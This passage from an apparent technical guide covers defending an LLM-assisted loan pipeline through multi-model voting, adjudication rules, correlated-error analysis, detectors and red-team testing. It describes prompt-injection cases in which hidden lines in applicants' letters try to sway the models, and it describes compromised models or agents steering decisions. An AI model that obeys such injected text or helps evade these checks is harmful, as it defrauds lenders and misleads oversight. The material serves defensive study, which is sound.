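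To estimate D, the lender can plant 20 manipulated applications a month, each with a false "approve" from the model. Reviewing them would take about five of the officers' 240 hours. After five months the lender would have 100 results, enough to estimate a refusal rate of 65% to within about nine percentage points. The rate at which officers refuse ordinary applications that an audit has confirmed as sound gives the other half of the formula. The planted cases should include hidden text and false but consistent figures, because obvious forgeries would test only whether officers were paying attention. Officers must not be able to recognise the planted cases, and the decision module must never pay out on them.

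The lender can also test whether the recommendation helps or harms. One trial design in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) randomises individual cases within each person's workload. The lender would show the recommendation from the start in a random half of cases and, in the rest, only after the officer had given her own judgement. If officers' initial judgements caught 65% of the planted applications without the recommendation but only 30% with it, the lender should have officers judge each case before they see the recommendation. Some planted applications should arrive on the busiest days, because an attacker who floods the queue would create similar conditions.

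## Using several models so that one compromise is not enough

A second model, like a second loan officer, adds protection only if it catches mistakes that the first one makes. If the lender rents a single model, an intruder in the supplier's systems can set the recommendation for all 10,000 applications a month. With models from three suppliers, that intruder would control one of the three recommendations on each application. How much this helps depends on the rule that combines the recommendations and on how often the models are wrong about the same application.

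### Standby, voting and checking

A standby is a second model that takes over when the main one is unavailable. Unlike the weaker fallback models, it should do the job about equally well. If each supplier's service is down 0.5% of the time, a lender with one supplier goes without recommendations for about 3.6 hours a month. A standby from a second supplier cuts this to about a minute if the two suppliers' outages are independent, or to more than 20 minutes if one outage in ten hits both, perhaps because they use the same cloud. The standby also needs its own confidence threshold, since a score of 82 may not mean the same thing from both models. A standby doesn't protect against manipulation, because only one model assesses each application.

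In a parallel arrangement, every model assesses every application and an adjudicator combines the results. The *Multi-Model Decision-Maker*, a design pattern from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, offers three ways to combine them: follow the majority, accept only identical results, or let an operator review the outputs and decide. The entry lists extra development effort, extra skills and slower training as drawbacks, but not the possibility that the models make the same mistakes.

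The lender can also have one model check another. This may cost less than a full parallel arrangement, because the checker could look only at the 4,000 or so applications that the main model marks for approval. It should assess each one from scratch, without seeing the main model's explanation, which may repeat text that the applicant injected.

Another model from the same supplier is a poor choice of checker. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used the most accurate model from each of several suppliers to grade other models' answers. Each grader overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. In some cases the overestimate was especially large for models from the grader's own supplier.

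### What one compromised model can achieve

Suppose three models each misjudge 5% of sound applications and 5% of unsound ones, and their errors are independent. In the last two columns of the table, an intruder controls one model and makes it give the wrong answer every time.

| Rule | Unsound loan approved, no intruder | Sound loan refused, no intruder | Unsound loan approved, one model compromised | Sound loan refused, one model compromised |
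|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model decides | 5% | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Majority of three | 0.73% | 0.73% | 9.75% | 9.75% |
| All three must agree, otherwise an officer decides | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Any one model may block the loan | 0.01% | 14.3% | 0.25% | 100% |

Suppose an intruder controls one of three models, and the other two each wrongly approve 5% of unsound loans, independently of each other. Under majority voting, the intruder needs one more vote, so an unsound loan goes through whenever either of the other models is wrong, which happens 9.75% of the time (1 − 0.95²). This is far better than the 100% for a single compromised model, but nearly twice the error rate of a single uncompromised one. If all three models must approve, both uncompromised models have to be wrong, which happens 0.25% of the time (0.05²). That figure counts only automatic decisions.

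An intruder who can't get loans approved can still block good ones. If any model may block a loan, a compromised model can refuse every applicant. Under the unanimity rule, it can send almost every application to the loan officers, who have time for 960 a month. Even without an intruder, the three models would disagree on 14% of applications, or about 1,425 a month. A rule that needs all three answers also stops working whenever one supplier is down. If each supplier is down 0.5% of the time, the rule fails for nearly 11 hours a month, compared with about three minutes for a rule that needs only two answers.

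The lender can use different rules for different actions. It might approve a loan only if all three models recommend it, refuse only if at least two recommend refusal, and send the rest to an officer. If 4,000 of the month's applications are sound and 6,000 are not, officers would get about 584 applications instead of 1,425. A compromised model could still send most sound applications to the officers, but the lender would notice quickly, because an uncompromised model disagrees with the other two in fewer than 5% of cases. An intruder who blocked only a few chosen applicants would be much harder to spot.

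Comparing two models can show that they disagree but not which one is right. That is enough if there is a safe way to respond to a disagreement. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes railway signalling near Gothenburg in which two separate programs computed the signals, and the lights turned red if the results differed. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and a lasting difference between them disconnected the system, since the aircraft could fly and land safely without it. Similarly, the lender can hold the loan when its two models disagree.

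### The adjudicator as a single point of failure

An intruder who controls the adjudicator doesn't need to control any of the models. The adjudicator therefore belongs in the decision module, behind the same isolation, and should be simple enough to test completely. With three models that can each return "approve", "decline", "refer" or nothing, there are only 64 combinations to test. Boiten (2015), in *Diversity and Adjudication*, warns that a complex adjudicator can defeat the purpose of having several versions, because it may fail too. If the lender had another LLM read the three models' explanations and pick a winner, a hidden line in the letter could reach that LLM through any of the explanations.

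Boiten compares adjudication rules mathematically. One difference that matters for security is what the adjudicator does when there are three possible answers and none has a majority. It could pick one of the three, but Boiten considers it safer to report an error, which for the lender means sending the case to an officer.

Missing answers are riskier because one of the rules ignores models that have failed and returns a result if the remaining ones agree. An intruder who controls one model could flood the other two suppliers with traffic until their models fail, and then decide every case alone. The lender should require two matching answers regardless of how many models respond.

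When models return scores, taking the median is safer than averaging them. Suppose a loan needs 70 points, two uncompromised models give an unsound application 52 and 58, and a compromised one gives it 100. The average is exactly 70, which would approve the loan, while the median is only 58. With one compromised model out of three, the median always stays within the range of the other two scores.

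Voting in stages can also reverse the result of a single vote among all the models. A lender that rents three models from each of three suppliers might take a majority within each supplier and then a majority of the suppliers. If all three of the first supplier's models and one from each of the others recommend refusal, the loan is approved by two suppliers to one, even though five of the nine models recommended refusing it. An intruder would need to control only four models, two from each of two suppliers, to decide the outcome.

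### Agreement without a trusted adjudicator

With a trusted adjudicator, a group of 2f + 1 models can outvote f compromised members, so the lender needs three models to withstand one compromise and five to withstand two. This holds only when the uncompromised models are all right about the case. The 9.75% in the table comes from cases where one of them is wrong.

A lender that doesn't want to rely on a single adjudicator could run several copies of the decision module in different data centres. The copies would have to agree on which loans to pay, even if one of them sends false results. A Byzantine fault-tolerant system keeps working correctly when some components behave arbitrarily or maliciously. Tolerating f faulty participants classically requires 3f + 1 participants in total, with at least 2f + 1 of them backing each decision. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*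 (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) applies this requirement to AI models.

Suppose one of three copies is compromised, and the other two, A and B, disagree because their data arrived at different times. A votes to pay the loan and B votes to refuse it. The compromised copy sends A a vote to pay and B a vote to refuse. A and B each count two votes for their own decision, so A pays the loan and B refuses it. If they compare the votes they received, neither can tell whether the other is misreporting the third copy's vote.

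With four copies, a decision needs three votes. Any two groups of three share at least two members, so if no more than one copy is compromised, at least one shared member is honest. An honest copy won't vote for two different outcomes, so two conflicting decisions can't both get three votes. Signed messages make it easier to catch a copy that sends conflicting messages to the others.

Such a protocol guarantees that the honest participants agree, but not that they are right. DeVadoss and Artzt give the example of a self-driving car in which four of five modules classify an object on the road as a plastic bag and one classifies it as a person. The car follows the majority and drives on. If the four share a flaw that made them misclassify a person, the car hits a pedestrian even though the protocol worked as designed. Another suggestion by deVadoss and Artzt is to restart or replace modules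 that often end up in the minority, which in this case would remove the only module that was right. They recommend models with different algorithms, hardware, training data and vendors so that a single flaw is less likely to affect them all.

### What shared errors do to the arithmetic

Three independent models that are each wrong 5% of the time give a wrong majority with a probability of

3 · 0.05² · 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.73%

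For 10,000 applications, this reduces the number of errors from 500 to about 73. Five models would bring it down to about 12.

Now suppose a fifth of each model's errors are common to all of them. On 1% of applications, every model is wrong. On the other 99%, each is wrong independently about 4.04% of the time, which keeps its total error rate at 5%. The probability of a wrong majority is then

0.01 + 0.99 · (3 · 0.0404² · 0.9596 + 0.0404³) ≈ 1.5%

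That is about 147 errors, twice as many as with independent models. Five models still make about 106 errors, and adding more cannot bring the total below 100. Once there are a few models, reducing the shared errors helps much more than adding another vote.

### Separately written programs

In the 1970s, engineers began to guard against software faults by having separate teams write the same program and choosing the final output by vote, a method called N-version programming. The expected gain in reliability depended on the assumption that programs written independently also fail independently.

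Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 programs that students at two universities wrote from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work, then ran all the programs on one million random test cases. 23 programs gave correct results in more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some cases eight failed together. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people tend to make the same mistakes in the same difficult places, and the students did name very similar parts of the task as the hardest.

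Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in the programmers' working environment would do little to prevent such shared failures.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. It paired 23 language models with three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of one million test cases, compared with the roughly 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The paper traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

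Voting still reduced failures, from 387 for the average program to 131 for the average group of three deciding by majority. But the benefit was uneven. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed, so the other 5,452 must have failed about 416 times each on average, slightly more than the average single program. If all the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once. Whether voting helped therefore depended almost entirely on whether two of the three programs shared a fault, which a company can't easily see in advance.

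A broader test had similar results. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models on 224 programming problems. On average, 88% of the programs that passed a basic check were fully correct, and a majority vote among five raised this to 91%. The vote achieved 44% of the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, but only 24% when all five came from the same model. Varying the wording of the instructions made almost no difference. Failures overlapped more on inputs at the limits of what a problem permitted, which is a security concern because attackers look for such inputs.

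### Language models that give the same wrong answers

Business decisions resemble multiple-choice questions more than programming tasks. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second comparison, of 349 models on questions that mostly had ten options, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

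Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or shared an underlying architecture. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Upgrading all three of its models could therefore leave the lender with fewer errors but a larger proportion of shared ones. In the most striking case, two models from different companies, with no publicly stated link between them, gave the same answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong, so a lender that rented both would gain little from the second vote.

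Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75²⁰). If they all used one model for the same job, 75% would get none. When the firms' models were drawn at random from the 20, about 20% of applicants still got none. Some of these may have been poor candidates, so this isn't a count of mistakes. Such agreement between models could still lead several lenders to refuse the same honest borrower, or let a fraudster take an application that worked at one lender and reuse it at another.

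Using more diverse models was not always worth a loss of accuracy. In the simulation, firms hired the best candidates when each used one of the newest models, even though those models agreed with one another more than randomly chosen models did.

### How many independent models a group is worth

A formula from statistics turns the correlation between errors into an effective number of models. If N models have errors of equal variance σ², and each pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of their average is σ² · (1 + (N − 1)r) / N. The average of M independent errors has variance σ²/M. The two are equal when

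M = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Ten models are equivalent to ten independent models if r is 0, but to only one if r is 1. As N grows, M approaches 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.5, a thousand models are equivalent to no more than two independent ones.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured the error correlation, r, between AI agents that bet on the answers to questions in a simulated market. Ten agents running the same small model had a correlation of 0.70, which makes them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was no more accurate with 40 agents than with 5, and it did no better than a single agent. Pairs of different models had a correlation of 0.40, so ten agents with that correlation would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

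Part of the correlation came from a training method that teaches models to give the answers people prefer. In one family of models, this training raised r from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a much larger one. The questions deal with common misconceptions, which may have inflated the correlation. The formula describes averages, so it only approximates the results of majority votes.

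The table applies these correlations to models that are each wrong 5% of the time. The calculation assumes, as before, that all the models share some errors and make the rest independently.

| Error correlation r | Wrong majority with three models | Lowest possible with more models | Three models are worth | Ten models are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73% | 0% | 3 | 10 |
| 0.19 (a fifth of errors shared) | 1.5% | 1.0% | 2.2 | 3.7 |
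| 0.40 | 2.3% | 2.1% | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 0.70 | 3.6% | 3.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 |

Voting among three models would roughly halve the error rate if their errors were as correlated as Begin and colleagues found between different models. It would cut the rate to about a seventh if the errors were independent. The correlation between the lender's own models could be higher or lower than the one Begin and colleagues found.

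Begin and colleagues also compared the market with a debate, in which agents read one another's arguments before answering. With one malicious agent out of ten, the debate was right 74% of the time and the market 68%. With nine malicious agents, the debate fell to 44% and the market to 60%. A lender whose models are mostly uncompromised might therefore gain accuracy by letting them discuss a case, but injected text could then spread from one model to the others.

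### Hard cases or shared habits

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that such studies may overstate how much models have in common. Whether two models agree too often depends on how often they should agree, and researchers have to choose that baseline. A simple baseline uses only each model's accuracy. But if some questions are harder than others, two unrelated models will both tend to fail on the hard ones. When Jo and colleagues reanalyzed Kim and colleagues' data with a baseline that included question difficulty, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs agreed slightly less often than the baseline predicted. Nikhil Garg co-wrote both papers.

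Jo and colleagues demonstrate a weakness in this correction. They have to estimate difficulty from the models' answers, so a mistake that all the models share looks like a hard question. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, almost no excess agreement remained, and it reappeared as they added models from other companies. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement without assuming dependence between the models. They don't claim to know which explanation is right for the models tested.

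The choice of baseline doesn't change the number of bad loans. Suppose each model is wrong about 1% of easy applications and 9% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each, and the models have nothing else in common. Each is still wrong 5% of the time overall, but the majority is wrong 1.2% of the time, instead of the 0.73% expected if their errors were fully independent. The choice does affect the remedy. A different supplier may help if the models fail together because they had the same training. If the application contains too little information, another model reading it won't help, but a phone call to the employer might.

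### Models that fail together under attack

These studies counted ordinary errors, and models may be more likely to fail together under attack. In the card-fraud experiment described at the start, 34 of the 36 altered frauds that got past one model also got past another. In *Redundancy and diversity in security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue that probability is a valid tool for security too, and that some basic insights from reliability engineering about redundant components still apply to attacks, including the importance of independence between layers of defence.

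If an attack gets past two checks with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between those two events, the probability that it gets past both is

p₁p₂ + r · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

If two checks each miss 10% of attacks, both will miss the same attack 1% of the time if their misses are independent, and 5.5% of the time if the correlation between their misses (r) is 0.5. The second check is still worth having in the correlated case, but it catches only 45% of the attacks the first one missed, compared with 90% if the misses were independent.

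Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tried to measure r for seven safeguards that protect language models from misuse. They found that people tend to confuse three different questions, which for the lender would be:

- Do the same kinds of fraud succeed against each model when the attacker prepares a separate application for each?
- Does one and the same application deceive several models?
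- How often does an attacker succeed who can adapt the application to all the models together?

The three answers are not interchangeable. The formula requires the answer about a single application, but the lender's losses depend on the attacker who adapts to the whole set of models.

The measurements did not show any pair of safeguards to be independent. Successes against different safeguards were correlated, but no more clearly than successes in two runs of the same attack without safeguards, which had a correlation of 0.62. Much of that overlap arose because some kinds of misuse were easier to achieve than others. In every comparison precise enough to tell, estimates that combined the safeguards' separate results overstated the protection from the complete set. One safeguard let through 3% of one kind of attack but 19% of another, so even a careful measurement of diversity holds only for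 the attacks tested. The experiments used two older, small models and tested safeguards against misuse, not loan fraud.

### Tracing what the models share

Before paying for a second or third model, the lender can list everything that could affect all of them at once.

| Shared cause | How it makes the models fail together | What the lender can do |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Two suppliers sell adapted versions of one model | Ask the suppliers, and compare the models' wrong answers on old applications |
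| Training data | Every model learns from the same poisoned loans | Train the models on separately chosen data |
| Supplier | An intruder or a withdrawn product affects all the supplier's models | Rent from different companies |
| Cloud or network | One outage makes all the models unreachable | Use separate providers, or keep one model in-house |
| Input extraction | The same hidden line reaches every model | Give the models different evidence |
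| Instructions | Every model follows the same ambiguous or mistaken rule | Have different people write and test them |

Suppliers may not reveal what their products are based on, so comparing the models' wrong answers is useful. The lender needs only a few hundred old applications with verified results. If two models are each wrong about 15 of 300 applications and their errors are independent, they would share about one error. If they share 12, the lender should probably count them as one model.

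Different suppliers can also depend on the same infrastructure. When Cloudflare's network failed in November 2025, it disrupted traffic for many otherwise unrelated companies. Two model services that relied on such a network could become unreachable at the same time, even though the lender had chosen separate suppliers to prevent this.

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, examine what happens when several models learn from one data set. If a rare group of good borrowers is missing from the data, all the models may refuse its members for lack of evidence. A group that makes up one in 10,000 applicants has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 10,000 (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). Retraining on the same sample with different random settings doesn't help here, so the lender would need more data. Such retraining can help when the errors come from chance in the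 training process, and Cohen and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the probability of a joint error then falls exponentially with the number of models.

Poisoned data is the opposite problem, because the fraud ring's repaid loans are present when they shouldn't be. Suppose the ring repaid 60 small loans and the lender divides its data among three models at random. Each model gets about 20 of the ring's loans, which may be enough to make all three treat the obscure employer as a good sign. If the lender instead keeps all the loans from one employer together, only one model is trained on the ring's loans. The other two may have no information about the employer, but nothing in their data favours it, so they can outvote the first.

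A model's instructions play the same role as the specification in the missile experiments. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier study that used three specifications in three different languages, but one person wrote them all, so they considered the specifications independent only in form. A lender is in a similar position if one employee writes the instructions for all three models. Changing only the wording may not help much, as the programming study found. However, Begin and colleagues reduced the error correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 by giving agents different roles, such as sceptic and domain expert.

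Sharing the input is probably the most serious weakness for the lender, because an applicant can exploit it without breaking into anything. If three LLMs from three suppliers all read the text of Carl's letter, each of them reads his hidden line. Some may resist it, but the lender has no guarantee of that. Three models with different evidence would be harder to deceive:

- an LLM that fills in the three fields from the letter, with a scoring rule that turns the fields and the form into a recommendation
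- a scoring model that uses only the account history
- a scoring model that uses only outside records, such as a credit register and the public register of employers

Only one of the three models now reads the letter, so the hidden line can't affect the other two. To win all three votes, Carl would also need a convincing account history and a clean record elsewhere, which take months to build. Splitting the information this way reduces accuracy, since each model has less to work with than one that sees everything. An honest applicant with a short account history might fail one of the three assessments and have to wait for an officer.

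To test whether using three models is worth the cost, the lender can give them the planted applications it already uses to test its officers. Suppose each model misses 20 of 100 planted applications. If the misses were independent, about one application would get past all three models (0.2³ = 0.8%), so eight getting through would suggest a shared weakness. The employees who prepare the applications should know all three models and revise the applications that get caught, because a real attacker has to deceive only the combination that the lender uses.

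## Putting the controls together in one loan pipeline

When a lender combines all these controls in one pipeline, the controls depend on one another. The lender therefore can't tell from figures for each control alone how much fraud the whole pipeline lets through or how many honest applicants it delays.

### The pipeline in order

| Control | Input | Output | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Form, documents, proof of identity | A case file with a number and a hash | No new applications enter |
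| Text extraction | The letter | Plain text, with a flag if it differs from the visible page | An officer reads the original |
| Detectors | The case file, the account history, earlier applications | A flag with a reason, or nothing | The lower fallback limits apply |
| Three isolated models | One kind of evidence each | A signed recommendation and score from each | The missing answer stays missing, and repeated failures open the circuit breaker |
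| Adjudicator | Three recommendations | Approve, refuse or refer | Every case goes on hold |
| Deferral rules | Confidence, amount, novelty, evidence the applicant wrote | Continue or refer | Every case goes on hold |
| Hard limits | Trusted records | Pay, refuse or refer | Automatic payouts stop |
| Loan officers | Original evidence and outside sources | A decision with a reason | Cases stay on hold, and no timeout approves them |
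| Payment system | A signed payment order | The payment, up to its own cap | No money leaves |
| Log and monitoring | Every step's input and output | Alarms and audit samples | Automatic payouts stop |

The adjudicator approves an application only if all three models recommend it, refuses it if at least two recommend refusal, and refers the rest to an officer. Any application that a detector flags also goes to an officer, whatever the models recommend.

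Yu proposes a similar order for AI agents, with identity and permission checks before anything that uses up resources, and logging last. In the agent framework he examined, programmers had written three rate limiters and three different checks on file paths, so a fix to one might not reach the others. The lender should keep a single copy of each rule and have every code path use it.

Each handover also needs a written definition of every field. In *How to deploy AI safely*, Zunger describes a loan analysis designed to use an applicant's average length of continuous employment over five years, but which receives the average length of each job. Consultants with many short contracts would then look unreliable. The number has the right format, so the decision module's checks would not catch the mistake.

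### Five cases

The woman who wants €6,000 passes the identity check, and the text of her letter matches the page. No detector flags her, all three models recommend approval, no limit applies, and the lender pays. If the detectors wrongly flag 2% of clean cases and each model independently declines 5% of sound ones, the pipeline automatically pays 84% of sound applicants (0.98 · 0.95³). Of 4,000 sound applicants a month, about 611 wait for an officer and 28 are wrongly refused.

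Another applicant asks for €9,000 and inflates his monthly income, stating €3,800 when his account shows €2,400. His debt repayments would come to €1,100 a month, which is 29% of the stated income but 46% of the income in the account. A consistency check flags the gap between the two incomes. Even if it didn't, the decision module would refuse the loan, because it applies its 40% limit to the account history.

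A more patient applicant has an accomplice pay him a false salary for six months. His form then matches his account, so the detectors find nothing and two models recommend approval. The model that uses outside records finds no record of the employer and recommends refusal, which sends the case to an officer. If the accomplice runs a real company and answers the officer's phone call, the lender may still lose the €9,000.

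Carl again asks for €9,500 and hides a line in his letter. The extraction software finds text that isn't visible on the page, and an officer sees the letter with and without the hidden line, side by side. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes something similar for grant applications, where software converts each document to a standard form and the evaluation includes a score for suspected injection.

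If Carl instead words the instruction so that no detector flags it, he can influence only the model that reads the letter. The other two recommend refusal because his account history and credit record are poor, and the lender turns him down.

The lender can also mark the letter as untrusted text, but how much this helps depends on the model. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four LLMs on résumés with embedded instructions. Separating the résumé from the model's own instructions could cut compliance with the embedded ones from about 96% to below 6%, although one model kept complying under one marking method. The model's justification contained a new error in all 93 comparisons where an attack reversed the decision, but in only 8 of the 2,098 where the decision stayed the same. A mismatch between the model's stated reasons and the document therefore deserves a separate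 flag.

In the fourth case, an intruder at one supplier makes the account-history model recommend approval for everyone. An unsound loan now gets through only if both other models are wrong. This happens to about 15 of 6,000 in a month, up from fewer than one before. Disagreements send 950 cases to the officers instead of 584. The cumulative-sum test raises an alarm on the first day, and an engineer removes the model from the vote.

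The adjudicator only counts recommendations under a fixed rule, so compromised agents can't persuade it with misleading arguments. In a simulated bank workflow in *MAStrike* (2026), attackers changed the instructions of two AI agents that checked identities and devices. Both agents then treated mismatched evidence as support for a password reset, and the coordinating agent went ahead with the reset despite contradictory evidence from other agents.

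In the last case, the supplier of the letter model goes down on the last working day of the month, just as 1,500 applications arrive instead of 500. At this rate, five failures occur in about two minutes and open the circuit breaker. Intake turns away 800 applications with unconfirmed identities. The other 700 go to the fallback rules, whose lower limits allow only 40 loans that day if each is for the maximum €1,500.

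Officers can review another 48 cases, so many honest applicants have to wait. Even if all 40 loans belonged to the attacker and passed the main models' recheck before payment, that day's loss could not exceed €60,000.

### Where the controls get in each other's way

Research mostly treats accidental failures and attacks separately, according to *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, a review of 60 studies (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026). But a weakness in handling one can expose the system to the other, and a control that protects the loan pipeline against one problem can make another worse.

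Officers' time is likely to run out first. Two officers can review 960 cases a month, which is enough for any one of the controls that refer cases. But with the figures used so far, disagreements between models produce 584 referrals, the detectors 288, the novelty rule 100, large loans perhaps 150 and planted test cases 20. Before removing any overlap, that is 1,142 cases, or about 285 hours of work for officers who have 240. Hiring a third officer would solve the problem. Setting the detectors' thresholds to fit the available review time would be cheaper, but more manipulated applications would then pass without a flag.

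Ready-made detectors can produce far more alarms. *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three on simulated financial tasks. Llama Guard 4 caught the most attacks (61%) but flagged 30% of harmless requests. At those rates, it would raise about 3,000 alarms a month at the lender, and only 2% of them would be for actual attacks.

Combining defences can also block more honest people than separate tests suggest. In résumé screening, *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) found that two defences together reduced attack success the most, by up to 43 percentage points, but wrongly rejected more candidates. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated from separate tests that their safeguards would together refuse 60% of harmless requests, but the complete set refused 83%.

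Requiring all three models to approve a loan lets one compromised model almost stop lending. If it declines everyone, about 3,600 sound applications a month go to officers, who would need 900 hours to review them, and the lender wrongly refuses another 390. The lender can remove a model from the vote when it disagrees with the other two on more than, say, 15% of a day's cases. The remaining two then have to agree, under lower loan limits.

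Removing one of the three models weakens protection, because two models together wrongly approve 0.25% of unsound loans, compared with 0.01% for three. An attacker might also get an uncompromised model removed by submitting many cases that only that model judges correctly, so a person should confirm the removal.

Isolation withholds data that detectors need. Each model call receives only one application, so no model can detect that twelve letters contain the same sentence or that six applicants share a phone number. The lender can let a separate detection service read all applications and return only flags, but an intruder in that service could read everyone's data. Replacing names and numbers with codes computed from a secret key reduces what an intruder learns, but the service could then find only exact matches and would no longer connect "Acme Ltd" with "Acme Limited".

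Every extra model supplier is another company that someone can break into. If each has a 2% chance of a break-in per year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one break-in among three suppliers is 5.9%. The vote limits which loans an intruder can get approved, but it doesn't protect the data the supplier receives. The lender can send each supplier only the evidence its model needs, and run one of the models itself. These measures reduce accuracy somewhat and require staff to maintain the in-house model.

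A fallback can skip checks because its designers want it to work when most other components have failed. If the fallback rules send instructions directly to the payment system, an outage also bypasses the detectors and the exposure limit. To prevent this, the fallback can replace only the models and send its results through the usual detectors and hard limits. However, a fault in those shared parts can then stop both paths, and nobody gets a loan automatically until someone repairs it.

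### How much gets through

Suppose three automatic layers, such as the detectors, the vote and the deferral rules, each miss 10% of manipulated applications. If their misses were independent, 0.1³, or 0.1%, of them would get past all three. At 100 manipulated applications a month, that is about one every ten months.

Now suppose the layers share half of their misses, so that all three miss the same 5% of manipulated applications. Their other misses almost never coincide, so about five of these applications get through each month. With automatic loans capped at €10,000, the lender could lose at most about €50,000 on them. Halving one layer's miss rate would hardly help if it removed only misses the other layers don't share. A cap of €5,000 would halve the maximum loss, but more honest applicants would have to wait for an officer.

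Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different checks on AI agents missed the same dangerous actions. The checks were a set of 174 fixed rules and several LLM judges. The table shows how many of 560 dangerous actions different combinations of these checks missed.

| Combination | Missed if independent | Actually missed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 1.4% | 1.3% |
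| Two judges from one company | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Three judges from one company | 0.2% | 4.6% |

Judges from different companies shared about as many misses where Yang had reliable records of which model had answered. With extra rules, the rule set alone missed a fifth fewer dangerous actions, but any group of three judges would already have caught the actions that the extra rules caught. For the lender, this is a reason to combine different kinds of check, such as a model and a comparison with the account history. But the standard rules missed 53% of dangerous actions in a field they did not cover. The test also did not include an adaptive attacker, who could write an action that matches none of the rules.

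A referral at the lender stops a fraud only if the officer then refuses the loan, so counting every referral as a catch can understate the miss rate. One of Yang's judges asked for human review of 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those requests counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't. Suppose the lender's automatic layers refuse 55 of the other 95 manipulated applications and refer 40. If officers recognise 65% of those 40, they approve 14, which brings the total that get through to 19. The €10,000 cap doesn't apply to loans that officers approve.

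The calculation also assumes that attackers keep sending the same mix of applications. An attacker who works out what the five successful applications have in common can send 100 like them, requesting €1 million in total. On a day when ordinary loans total €0.9 million, the daily cap of €1.2 million leaves room for €300,000 of fraud, so the loss depends on how many days pass before the lender notices.

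### Testing the whole pipeline

No evaluation from 2025 or 2026 appears to cover all four kinds of control in one business pipeline. *FinVault* probably comes closest to a lender's situation. Yang and colleagues built 31 simulated financial workflows with databases that an AI agent could change, and attacked each of 107 weaknesses with eight techniques. In the credit and lending group, between 2.7% and 41.3% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. They tested detectors separately and did not include loan officers, fallbacks or voting among several models.

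Engelberg and colleagues propose software that would work out which attacks on a component can violate which requirements of a business process. So far they have demonstrated it only on a recruitment example.

The lender therefore has to test its own pipeline. In a red-team exercise, it authorises people to attack a complete copy of the pipeline. The testers should know the rules, thresholds and detectors, because a real attacker may learn them. They can simulate a break-in at a supplier by replacing one model's recommendations with their own.

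An attack that produces a payment order should count as successful, whatever the model's reply. *GreyZone* (2026) points out that a reply that appears to comply with an attack doesn't prove that the action happened, and that the reply may not mention effects elsewhere. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) scores how far each attack progresses towards its goal, which makes failed attacks informative too. A malicious application that only the last control stopped should worry the lender more than one stopped at intake.

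The team should also try several attack techniques against each weakness. In *FinVault*, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average attack success rate, at 6.7%, but 26% of the weaknesses could be exploited with at least one of the eight techniques.

The lender can measure what each control adds by repeating the same attacks with one control removed at a time. This test can understate a control's value if another control does the same job. *ResumeShield* (2026) tested 72 résumés with injected text, and every attack succeeded without a defence. Three filters alone reduced the success rate to 16.7%. A fence that separates the résumé from the instructions reduced it to zero with or without the filters, so removing the filters from the complete system changed nothing. The lender should therefore also test each control by itself.

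In a failover drill, staff switch off one component and check that the pipeline responds as planned. They should do this for the detectors, the adjudicator and the log as well as the models. One drill should combine an outage with a flood of test applications, because a real attack puts pressure on the officers' queue and the fallback at the same time.

Replaying past cases in fallback mode is a less expensive test. Suppose audits have confirmed 40 manipulated applications, of which the main models approved 4 and the fallback rules would approve 18. At €10,000 per loan, the main models' approvals put €40,000 at risk. The fallback rules limit each loan to €1,500, so their 18 approvals would put €27,000 at risk. The replay can't measure how many more applications an attacker would send after forcing a fallback.

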